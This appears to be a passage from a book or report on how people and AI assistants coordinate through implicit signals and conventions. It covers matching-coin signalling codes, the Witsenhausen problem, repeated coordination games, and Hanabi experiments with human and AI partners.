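In the four-intent example, Ana's signal didn't lower her payoff, because the tram and the bus were equally good. More often, an informative action has a slightly lower payoff. In bridge, a player may open with one club to signal having no dominant suit, but the pair may then have to play that bid. Wittur (2018) points out in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions* that much of the older theory let the informed player send signals that didn't affect the payoff. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Neyman,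 Gossner and Hernandez, 2006) studied the case where the signals are the actions that earn the payoff.

In their matching game, a fair coin lands on 1 or 2 in each round. Just before each toss, Ana and the assistant both name a result, and they win the round if both are right. Ana knows all the results in advance, but the assistant knows none. After each round, both see the toss and each other's guess. They can agree on anything before Ana learns the results, but afterwards they can communicate only through their guesses.

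If Ana always names the correct result, the assistant learns only what it can already see, and they win half the rounds. *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) analyses two simple codes that win more often.

The first code divides the rounds into pairs. In the first round of each pair, Ana ignores the toss and names the result of the second round of the next pair. The assistant guesses that result in both rounds of the next pair. They always win the second round of a pair, and they win the first only if both guesses happen to be right, which has probability ¼. Their average win rate is $\tfrac12(1 + \tfrac14) = 0.625$.

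A code for groups of three wastes less. Ana tells the assistant which result will be more common in the next group, and the assistant guesses that result in all three rounds. Three quarters of the time the group splits two to one, so the assistant is wrong once. The pair loses that round whatever Ana guesses, so she uses her guess to announce the majority of the following group. In the remaining quarter all three results are the same. She then has to use one of her guesses to send the message, and that guess is correct half the time. The pair wins $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac56 = \tfrac{17}{24}$ of the rounds, about 0.708.

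How far can this go? Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, state the limit in terms of entropy and mutual information, the measures introduced earlier for messages. Let $X$ be the toss, $A$ Ana's guess and $B$ the assistant's. Over a long game, a pattern of play is achievable only if

$$I(X;B) \le H(A \mid X, B).$$

The left side measures how much the assistant's action reflects the state. The right side measures how much freedom Ana's action still has once the state and the assistant's action are fixed. If she always does the obviously right thing, the right side is zero, and the assistant's action can't depend on the current toss. With a suitable code, Ana and the assistant can come as close as they like to any pattern that satisfies the condition. Ana plays in long blocks and uses her choices in each block to tell the assistant what to do in the next one.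 *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) describes the best payoff as what a direct message would allow if its information content obeyed the same constraint.

The best score in the matching game follows in a few lines. Since $I(X;B) = H(X) - H(X \mid B)$, the condition is the same as

$$H(X) \le H(X, A \mid B).$$

The left side is 1 bit, because the coin is fair. For any guess by the assistant, there are four combinations of toss and Ana's guess, and only one of them wins. If the pair wins a fraction $w$ of the rounds, the right side is largest when the three ways of losing are equally common, so

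$$1 \le w\log\frac1w + (1-w)\log\frac{1}{1-w} + (1-w)\log 3.$$

The largest $w$ that satisfies this is about 0.8107. In the best code, Ana and the assistant are each wrong in about one round in eight. If Ana signalled only in rounds that the assistant was going to lose anyway, the same inequality would limit $w$ to about 0.773, so they do better when she also spoils some rounds that they would have won. Cuff and Zhao also found that the limit stays the same if the assistant never sees the past tosses, although the code must then be quite different.

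All these gains depend on the agreement. If Ana uses the code for pairs and the assistant doesn't know that she is signalling, she wastes her opening rounds. The result is worse if the assistant knows the code but swaps the meanings of 1 and 2.

| How they play | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|
| Best agreed code | about 0.811 |
| Agreed code for groups of three | 0.708 |
| Agreed code for pairs | 0.625 |
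| No signalling | 0.5 |
| Code for pairs, assistant unaware of it | 0.375 |
| Code for pairs, assistant swaps 1 and 2 | 0.125 |

Ana should use the code for pairs only if she thinks the assistant is more likely than not to know it.

A person and an assistant often each know something the other doesn't. Finch describes a version of the guessing game with four equally likely results, 1 to 4. Ana knows in advance whether each result is odd or even, and the assistant knows whether it is low or high. They can win half the rounds with a fixed plan and no signalling. Ana says 1 for odd and 4 for even, and the assistant says 1 for low and 4 for high, so both are right whenever the result is 1 or 4. If both use some of their guesses to signal what they know about later results, they can win up to about 73% of rounds.

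### A shared code with a misaligned context

Two agents who have agreed on a code may still apply it to different things. *The role of common “context” in signaling* (Grover and Langbort, 2011) studies this using a problem that Hans Witsenhausen posed in 1968. The problem has only two agents, who each act once, but nobody had found its exact solution by 2011.

Suppose Ana has a cart somewhere in a long corridor, and a robot has to go to it. Ana knows exactly where the cart is and can push it a distance $u$, which adds a penalty of $k^2u^2$. The robot's sensor is wrong by up to a metre, and the square of the robot's final error is added to the penalty. They want to keep the total low in the worst case. If Ana leaves the cart alone and the robot trusts its sensor, the worst-case total is 1.

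If the penalty for pushing is small, they can do better by agreeing on marks every two metres. Ana pushes the cart to the nearest mark, and its position serves as her signal. The robot goes to the mark closest to its sensor reading, which is always the right one. Ana never pushes the cart more than a metre, so with $k^2 = 0.1$ the total penalty is at most 0.1.

Now suppose that the robot measures from a different starting point, up to $a$ metres from Ana's, and that neither of them knows the difference. They can put the marks further apart to be safe, but then Ana has to push further and the robot's idea of each mark is still off. The worst case for this scheme costs at most

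$$k^2(1+a)^2 + a^2.$$

With $k^2 = 0.1$, this is 0.475 for a difference of half a metre and 0.964 for 0.8 metres. Above about 0.82 metres, the scheme no longer guarantees anything better than ignoring each other. Grover and Langbort prove that no scheme does better once the difference can exceed a metre, the size of the sensor's error. The sensor's error can then cancel the difference exactly, so the robot detects nothing unusual while its estimate of the cart's position is off by up to a metre. Whether any scheme does better between 0.82 and 1 metre is an open question.

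In this problem the two agents needed a common language and also what Grover and Langbort call a common context. Ana could have the same trouble with a code in which taking the first tram after the notice means she wants the quiet coach. If her phone and the assistant received the notice a few minutes apart, she and the assistant could both remember the code perfectly and still disagree about which tram was the first. When the agents play repeatedly and see how well they did each time, they can learn the difference and correct for it.

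### Signals that robots give and read

Roboticists faced the same choice between codes and inference when they put robots into corridors with people. In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) call communication implicit if the observer must extract the information from context and common ground, as when a robot slows down to let someone pass. Explicit communication is deliberate and unambiguous. It can be speech, a coloured light or a siren, provided people already know what it means.

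Their robot could communicate both by changing its motion and by sending a signal to a device worn by the person whose path it was about to cross. A planning program predicted how people would react to each and chose between them. In a user study, people found this robot easier to understand than one that only avoided collisions, trusted it more, and made less effort to get past it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the worn device from that of the better motion, but it does show that a robot can combine a small protocol with movements that people interpret for themselves.

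In more recent work the machine does the interpreting. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for games in which two players share control and can't talk. The agent treats its partner's sequences of actions as signals of intent, using a set of small automata, one for each action it could take in reply. It did far better than players who didn't coordinate, and nearly as well as players who could communicate directly.

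Behaviour can also clarify an incomplete instruction. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman tidying a room who asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Her words don't identify an object, but she has just put several books into a box, so the robot can infer that she is collecting books and look for one on the sofa.

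Wan and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this in two stages. It first uses the person's words and earlier actions to infer what she wants the robot to do, then plans the robot's moves. On HandMeThat, a test with many such requests in simulated households, it succeeded 64.5% of the time on average. It did better than networks that went straight from the request to the moves, and than GPT-4 Turbo prompted to follow the same two stages. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current language models. But the two-stage approach also helped GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests that inferring intent explicitly is useful whatever model does it.

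The robot in this test must work from a single request, and the simulated person pursues her goals rationally and one at a time. A real person might pick up a book only because it was in her way. The robot could then misread her goal, as could an assistant that saw Ana tap her card at the tram stop when she was only running an errand.

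## Forming a convention during the interaction

If cancellations keep happening, Ana and her assistant can also rely on what worked last time. Suppose both stations suit her equally well and she and the assistant have never discussed which to use. The first time, they can only guess. If they both choose North and she gets home, they have a reason to choose North again.

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed repeated games of this kind. As with the identical levers, the players can only choose at random at first. Once they match, they use the match as a precedent. With two stations, they miss each other on the first attempt with probability ½, on the first two with probability ¼, and so on, so the expected number of failures is

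$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1.$$

### More options and longer relationships

Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2020), in *Optimal protocols for the most difficult repeated coordination games*, found the fastest method for any number of options $m$, assuming both players follow the same rule. Three options are easier than two. If Ana tries the first and the assistant tries the second, only the third remains untried, so both can choose it next. With five options, they should also choose untried ones after a miss.

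With six or more, a different rule is faster on average. After the first miss, each player tosses a private coin and either stays with their own first choice or moves to their partner's. They match when exactly one of them moves, which happens half the time. A first miss therefore leads to one more failure on average, and the expected total is

$$2\left(1 - \tfrac1m\right),$$

which is always below 2.

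Ana and her assistant can do better because they both know which of them is the human and which is the assistant. If Ana stays with her first choice and the assistant copies it, they fail at most once. Without a prior agreement, no method has fewer expected failures, because the first attempt is a blind guess.

| Number of options | Expected failures, same rule for both | Expected failures if the assistant copies Ana |
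|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Copying works only if Ana expects it. If she goes where the assistant bought last time, they swap stations and miss each other again. Kuusisto and Rönnholm point out that two computers could do this forever if they took their "coin tosses" from the same pseudorandom number generator.

For strangers who pull one of ten identical levers once, an agreement is worth 0.9 points. If they play repeatedly and remember what happened, it is worth at most 1.8 points in total, however long they continue. With two stations, having no agreement causes about one failure on average, whether there are ten cancellations or a hundred.

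But the failures all come at the start, and Ana is the one left standing at North with a non-refundable seat from South. If her train is cancelled once a year, it may take years before the successes from learning by experience seem to outweigh the early failures. She may also face the same problem with every new kind of decision, unless the earlier precedents carry over.

### What counts as doing the same thing again

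A pair that has matched at one of two stations can match again if both repeat their choice or both switch, as in Treutlein and colleagues' two-round lever game. Goyal and Janssen (1996) argue in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that following a precedent therefore requires a convention of its own. This problem disappears if there are three options and the first attempt succeeds, because nothing then distinguishes the two remaining options, so repeating is the only rule both can follow reliably.

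They also show that what counts as "the same choice" depends on how each player describes the options. In their example, one player thinks in terms of "top" and "bottom", while the other uses the invented word "tottom", which means top until a certain date and bottom afterwards. Both resolve to stick to their choice, but after that date their choices no longer match, and each could accuse the other of having changed.

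Something similar could happen to Ana without any strange words. Suppose she and the assistant first match at North on a day when the earliest train leaves from there. She remembers "North", while the assistant records "the station with the earliest train". They will keep matching until the timetable changes and the earliest train leaves from another station.

In some of Haller and Crawford's examples, players occasionally make a move that is worse for them whatever their partner does, hoping to create a precedent useful enough to make up for the loss later.

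According to *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games*, people learn this way when the task takes little thought and they see little information. Complexity and irrelevant details hinder this learning, and people don't always find the best strategy even when there is only one.

### Who moves, and who pays for it

Switching to match a partner may have a cost. Ballard and Boosey (2024), in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, paired students who each had two coloured platforms and didn't know which of their colours was compatible with which of their partner's. In each period, a compatible pair earned 190 points each and an incompatible pair 120. Switching platforms cost 0, 10 or 30 points, depending on the session. When switching cost points, both students wanted a match but each preferred the other to switch.

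The cost makes both hesitate. Let a match be worth 1 more than a mismatch, and let switching cost $c$. In a single round that starts from a known mismatch, each player in the symmetric equilibrium switches with probability $(1-c)/2$. Exactly one of them switches with probability

$$2\cdot\frac{1-c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+c}{2} = \frac{1-c^2}{2}.$$

When switching had a cost, the students switched even less often than the theory predicts for the repeated game.

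Once a pair has matched, both players should stay where they are. But among pairs that found a match, only 64% kept it for the rest of the game when switching carried no penalty, 46% when the penalty was 10 points and 74% when it was 30. If one student broke the match, the history of play gave the two players different roles, and most of the partners who had stayed put refused to move at all and left it to the other to switch back.

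In other sessions, a compatible pair succeeded only half the time, so a failure no longer proved that the platforms were incompatible. The students knew they had a one in three chance of starting with a match. If both stayed and saw a failure, that chance fell to one in five by Bayes' rule, and after a second failure it fell to one in nine. A single success proved that the platforms were compatible, and most students who had seen one correctly stayed through later failures.

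Ballard and Boosey note that players with different switching costs could use the difference as a focal point. Switching costs usually differ between a person and an assistant. The assistant can change stations at no cost until it buys the ticket, while Ana would have to walk back across town, so it makes sense for the assistant to adapt to her.

### Shorthand between familiar partners

People also build conventions while they talk. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, adapted a task that Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had used in 1986 to study how people come to share meanings. Two students had the same 16 pictures of office scenes. The "manager" had to describe eight of them in a given order so that the "employee" could pick them out. They swapped roles each round and earned more the faster they finished.

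One pair first described a picture as three people, two computers, men in ties, a woman with short blond hair, and someone pointing at a chart. After several rounds, they just said "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching". The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 95 in the tenth and 48 in the twentieth.

The researchers then took a manager and an employee from one pair and added an employee from another. The average time jumped to 130 seconds. It was still 61 seconds over the last five of the ten rounds that followed, compared with 52 over the last five rounds before the change. In total, the newcomer's arrival added about 340 seconds over the ten rounds. Groups that had three members from the start were no slower than pairs, so the delay came from differences between the pairs' languages, not group size.

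These times also roughly indicate how much of the improvement was specific to the partner rather than the task. The newcomers took 146 seconds in their first round with the new manager. They were still much faster than beginners, but they had lost about half of the 201-second improvement that pairs had made over 20 rounds. The familiar employees slowed down too, because they had to wait while the manager explained things they already understood.

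People don't anticipate this. When the students guessed how long the enlarged groups would take, with a bonus at stake, their average guess was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86. Three quarters of the guesses were too low.

An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations is a new partner every time. Even if Ana remembers that North worked, she and the assistant still miss each other half the time if it picks a station at random. When they have developed a shorthand, she may do worse than a stranger would, since she might say "PowerPoint" to an assistant that has never heard her full description.

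### A robot that teaches its own code

Shih and colleagues had studied how robots can learn people's conventions. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) reversed the roles in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, where a robot arm chose the convention and taught it to the person using the joystick.

Suppose a person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm to a notepad that lies beside a marker. If she pushes straight towards the notepad, the robot can hardly tell which object she wants. One push would be enough if the robot took "up" to mean the notepad and "down" to mean the marker, and she knew this code. To teach her the code, the robot guesses what she wants and helps her reach it by a slightly exaggerated route, moving the arm upwards on its way to the notepad. Next time, she can push the joystick the way the arm moved.

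Let $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ be the probability, under the robot's code, that a person who wants object $\theta$ would make movement $a$ when the arm is in position $s$. If $\theta^*$ is the robot's best guess, it chooses the movement that solves

$$\max_a \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \theta^*)}{\sum_\theta \pi(a \mid s, \theta)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\theta^*}(s) - Q_{\theta^*}(s,a) \le \epsilon.$$

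The fraction measures how clearly the movement would signal that object. $V$ is the value of finishing the task optimally, and $Q$ is the value of making movement $a$ first and then finishing optimally, so the robot may give up at most $\epsilon$ of that value to teach. In theory, a person who has to find the code by trial and error keeps making occasional mistakes, and the total grows at least logarithmically with the number of attempts. If she copies the robot, the expected total stays below a fixed limit.

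Twenty-seven people tried the system, nine in each of three groups. One group had a robot that helped but didn't demonstrate its code, another had the same robot with written instructions, and the third had the robot that taught. A trial counted as a success if the person completed the task with fewer joystick inputs than average. When people reached for a soup can or a notepad, the group with the teaching robot succeeded significantly more often than the group without guidance in all three arrangements of the objects, and significantly more often than the group with written instructions in two of the three. The group with the teaching robot also outperformed the other two when the code was deliberately odd, with small left-and-right movements meaning "open the drawer" and large ones meaning "soup can".

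The written instructions came from online workers who described the code in their own words, such as "left and down" for the notepad, so a carefully written manual might have done better. What people learned also didn't transfer. When they controlled the arm with the objects in a new place, their movements were only 2 to 4% clearer than before. However, the robot wasn't helping in that test, and people may have seen no reason to exaggerate their movements.

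Eight of the nine people with the teaching robot learned its code after one or two tries. The ninth never did, mistaking the exaggerated movements for interference and pushing the joystick the opposite way to cancel them. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest adding written instructions to explain why the arm moves as it does.

### Silence as a signal

In the card game *The Mind*, partners can coordinate only through timing. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) uses a two-player version with cards numbered 1 to 100. Each player gets one card on the first level, two on the second, and so on up to ten. Together they must play all their cards in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating.

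One possible convention is to wait half a second for every number between the last card played and your own lowest card. If the last card was 20, a player with a 60 waits 20 seconds. Two players who keep exactly the same tempo never make a mistake, but they waste time because they ignore what they could infer from each other's silence. Suppose a partner with a 30 would stay silent for ten seconds one time in fifty, and a partner with an 80 would do so nine times in ten. If both cards were equally likely to begin with, ten seconds of silence makes the 80 forty-five times as likely as the 30, so a player with a 60 can play sooner.

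The pair also has to settle on a tempo. Some of the programs that served as partners in the study adjusted theirs after every card. If the last wait was $t$ seconds and the card was $g$ higher than the one before, the new estimate of the tempo was

$$\hat\tau_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,\hat\tau_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,\frac{t}{g}.$$

If a program starts with an estimate of half a second per number and its partner takes a full second, the program raises its estimate to 0.65 seconds. After five cards, the initial estimate makes up about a sixth of the current estimate.

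The researchers tested 150 people and a range of AI models with these programs. People generally did best with partners that treated silence as evidence, and usually seemed to reason this way themselves when their partner's behaviour wasn't too simple. The strongest language models did too, and some matched or beat people's scores. AI agents that played through the same screen as people were about as accurate but took much longer.

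People also improved during the game. With partners that adjusted their tempo, Yang and colleagues compared how often players went too early in the first and last thirds of their cards:

| Partner | People, first third | People, last third | GPT-6, first third | GPT-6, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wait per number | 18.8% | 12.6% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Silence as evidence | 14.6% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 7.2% |

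The partners' own error rates hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from the people. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 adapted little. That is clear for the first kind of partner, but with the second, GPT-6's error rate fell by about the same proportion as people's. GPT-6 also played only ten games with each kind of partner, compared with thirty for people, so a moderate improvement would be hard to detect.

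At regular intervals, a program gave the text-based models the elapsed time and prompted them to wait or play. When the interval was shortened from one second to a half or a quarter, their timing often changed, as if they were counting prompts rather than seconds. A person used to such an assistant's tempo could fall out of sync with it after an update that changed only how often the software prompts it.

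## Experiments with people and AI in Hanabi and other cooperative games

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, partners also have to interpret each other's moves, but here they can give hints. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. The team tries to build a stack of each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. The team shares eight hint tokens. A hint uses one, and a discard restores one. Playing a card that doesn't fit loses the team one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the number of cards played successfully, up to 25.

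Suppose the assistant tells Ana that one of her cards is green. Taken literally, the hint means only that this card is green and her others aren't, which Hu and colleagues call grounded information. If she and the assistant have agreed to give colour hints only for cards that are ready to play, the hint also means that she should play it. They can then build further conventions on this one. For example, Ana could leave such a card in her hand to signal that something else is more urgent.

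### The H-Group's conventions

According to its *About* page, H-Group, a community of players, started in February 2016 and wrote down its conventions because the list kept growing. The conventions are a protocol, since members agree on them before a game. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide*, which takes about an hour to work through, compares playing without the basics to people looking for each other in a dark room with their arms flailing.

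H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* gives the main rules. A hint may point out several cards, but it normally has one "focus". If the hint includes the player's oldest unhinted card, that card is the focus. Otherwise, the focus is the leftmost of the newly hinted cards. The hint means either "play this now" or "don't discard this". It can mean "don't discard this" only if the focus is the oldest unhinted card and is important, such as a 5 or the last remaining copy of a card the team needs.

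A hint can also give information about cards it doesn't point out. Suppose nobody has played the red 1 or 2, and a player gives a "play this" hint for a red 3. The hint means that the team already holds the red 1 and 2. Players first look for them among their hinted cards. If they find no match, they play their unhinted cards from left to right without knowing what they are, a move called a finesse.

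Other communities have different rules that also work. In the forum thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, a player warns newcomers that people on the site Board Game Arena mostly use another system, which doesn't give the oldest card priority in colour hints. If a colour hint points out the oldest card and a newer one, players from the two communities could disagree about which card it means. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* says that a game is doomed if its players follow different conventions, and recommends discussing conventions beforehand. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, writes that following conventions too rigidly hurts players in the game's harder variants.

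### How often people beat the literal odds

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) uses records of games played by people to measure how far players go beyond the literal content of hints. For each play, it calculates the exact probability that the card would fail, given only the hints so far and the cards in view.

Suppose Ana knows from hints that her oldest card is red or blue and isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Besides the cards on the stacks, she can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. Eight unseen cards fit the hints: one red 2, one red 3, one red 4, one red 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s can be played successfully, so if she takes the hints literally, playing the card has a 5/8 chance of failing.

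If $\hat p_i$ is this probability for play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it didn't, the convention gap over $N$ plays is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat p_i - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i.$$

If Ana played 100 such cards and 20 failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 20 = 42.5 percentage points. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero as games accumulate if three conditions hold:

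1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal information they reveal.
3. The player acts only on what the game record shows.

Every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits the record is then equally likely, so the literal probability is correct. A partner who picks one of Ana's cards at random and names its colour meets the second condition, but one who prefers to hint at playable cards doesn't. In a simulation of about two million plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

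| Who played the cards | Predicted to fail | Failed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with human partners | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based programs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The programs' gap is close to zero mainly because they took few risks. About 82% of the cards they played were certain to fit. On their other plays, the gap was −3.5 points, compared with +45.2 for people with human partners. If those people had always chosen the safest card by the literal odds, their plays would have failed 15.6% of the time on the same turns, three times as often as they did.

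### Partners that reason about intent

The human-AI games came from an earlier experiment in which 228 people played with one of three programs, chosen at random for each game. Outer gave hints that told the person something new. Intentional chose each hint to prompt a particular action. Full did the same, and also interpreted the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

| AI partner | Person's plays predicted to fail | Failed | Gap in points | Failed when played right after a hint |
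|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 30.8% |

People took similar risks with all three programs, but their plays failed about twice as often with Outer. Outer's hints carried slightly more literal information. Each ruled out 39% of the remaining possibilities for the person's hand, compared with about 36% for the other two programs. Outer's hints were less useful because they more often pointed to cards that weren't ready to play. The difference also appeared when the same people played with both programs. Among those who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer, 22 had a larger gap with Full and none had a smaller one.

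People could also read too much into an AI partner's moves. When they played a card that no hint had pointed out, the play failed 84.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 72.2%. With human partners, such plays failed 22.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 68.5%. Perhaps some people mistook the AI's moves for a finesse, but the records don't show whether they did.

If the first and third conditions hold, a positive gap shows that the partner's choices carried more than literal information. It doesn't show how much more, whether the player understood it, or whether the two players share a convention. Fukushima and colleagues simulated a program that simply plays the card a hint points to, and its gap reached +15.5 points with a partner that hinted at playable cards. A large gap also doesn't necessarily mean good play. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 points and failed 15.4% of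 the time, while Intentional and Outer had a gap of zero and almost never failed. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel each other out.

The ten-point difference between human and AI partners is hard to interpret because the two sets of games came from different groups of people. The human pairs played on Hanab Live, the website the H-Group uses, and may have chatted or used timing as a signal. In the games with AI partners, two people contributed 53% of the human plays. The comparison between Full, Intentional and Outer is more reliable because the programs were assigned to players at random.

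### What off-belief learning finds without an agreement

Off-belief learning, whose agents removed the wall in Cat and Dog, builds its interpretations of moves in levels. At level 1, an agent uses only the grounded information in hints. At level 2, it interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, and each later level builds on the one before. A level 2 agent that sees its partner pass up a promising move can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it.

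Hu and colleagues prove that the method has a unique result at each level. Designers who use it separately should therefore get compatible agents without agreeing on a code, although they still have to choose the same method and starting point. Level 1 agents scored 20.92 out of 25 in Hanabi when paired with themselves, so grounded information is enough to earn most of the points.

The convention gap rose from +1.6 points at level 1 to +21.7 at level 5. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, traced about three quarters of the level 5 gap to plays made immediately after the partner named the card's colour. Based on the literal odds, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. People had almost the same gap on these plays. The agents had arrived level by level at the rule that a colour hint means "play this", which people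 can just tell each other.

The agents didn't learn the finesse. When people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint about a different card, 69.6% of the plays should have failed going by the literal information in the hints, but only 5.7% did. A second collection of human games showed the same pattern, although it came from the same community of players. Agents at level 5 rarely tried such plays and gained little when they did. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method may be unable to express this kind of hint, because each level starts from what the hint would have meant under a fixed earlier policy.

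People can evidently use conventions that these agents lack, but they aren't better players overall. Level 5 agents averaged 24.16 in self-play, while the human pairs averaged 18.52.

Fukushima and Puphal also measured how much worse the agents score without their main convention. When the researchers stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents mostly played the same cards a turn later. Never letting them play a card known only by its colour lowered the score by 5.77 points. The agents couldn't retrain after either change, so a pair that could adapt would probably lose less. Blocking eight kinds of play one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84, because the agents could no longer replace one signal with another.

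### Bots that stand in for people

Experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore built "human proxies", neural networks that play Hanabi roughly as people do. They started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab Live, played by people who followed H-Group conventions, and trained networks to imitate the players' moves.

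Networks trained only to imitate people were brittle, scoring zero in about 71% of three-player games. The researchers then trained the networks further through self-play, penalising them for drifting away from human choices. The resulting proxies scored zero in only about 0.3% of three-player games. In positions from unseen games, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the human player's move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the pure imitators' did.

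The table shows how well various partners did with the two-player proxies:

| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| The proxy itself | 22.76 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Agent trained to play with an imitator of people | 19.41 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with written H-Group conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 |

Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player games for others to learn from, but the best result came from off-belief learning, which used no human games. The written conventions nearly doubled the average score of DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, but it still lost all its lives in at least half of its games. With three players, it scored 14.62 with the conventions and 14.38 without them, but there were only 100 games per condition, too few to tell whether the conventions helped. The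 researchers add that they still need to test the proxies with live people.

### Programs written for unfamiliar partners

Newer models have done much better with partners they have never met. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write complete programs to play cooperative games. Each model received the rules, the goal of scoring well with independently developed partners, and up to two hours to write, test and revise its program. It could not test the program with the partners the program would later meet. The finished program played without further help from the model, and all its partners were programs too.

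One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Some of its kitchens require players to settle on a convention during play. Averaged over the six kitchens, the scores were as follows:

| Method | With the partner it was developed with | With a partner from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
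| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

In the two kitchens that require a new convention, no earlier method in the comparison scored above 23 with a partner from a separate run. The programs written by language models scored between 120 and 218. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

Chirra and colleagues found similar results in Yokai, a memory game in which players try to group face-down cards by colour. In the version with nine cards and imperfect memory, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 in cross-play, and those written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.5. Other-play scored zero, and human pairs had averaged 5.7, though over only 25 games.

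The models had no agreement with each other, but they may have learned similar habits from their training data or seen the games before. To check whether they had seen the games, Chirra and colleagues asked them about the kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them, and no model could reconstruct a layout exactly. The programs also remained compatible in two new kitchens the researchers designed. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain most of the success, although shared assumptions about how a sensible partner behaves still might.

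The stated goal also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise the score with their own partner program, the more capable models wrote programs whose scores fell more with unfamiliar partners. These models were better both at inventing private conventions and at avoiding them when the goal required it.

Hayler and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of nine simple games when they chose one move at a time. The programs these models wrote also did badly, but the models had only a single attempt to write them. Chirra and colleagues used newer models and let them test and revise their programs. They report that revision seems essential for consistently good cross-play, and that weaker models still do worse.

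Language models can coordinate with strangers, but they still sometimes fail. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that did well in the kitchens, yet it rarely took the safe option in Cat and Dog when it chose its moves directly. An assistant improvising in conversation is closer to a model choosing its moves directly than to a program that took two hours to write.

### Hanabi conventions supplied in words

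Chirra and colleagues also tested an explicit agreement. For some Hanabi runs, they gave the models the H-Group's Level 1 conventions in writing, with worked examples. The programs then played with two kinds of stand-in for people. One was the set of two-player human proxies. The other was Will-Hanabi, a bot from the player community, which follows the Level 1 conventions. The table shows average scores:

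| Player | Partner from a separate run | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no written conventions | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with them | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no written conventions | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with them | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
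| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

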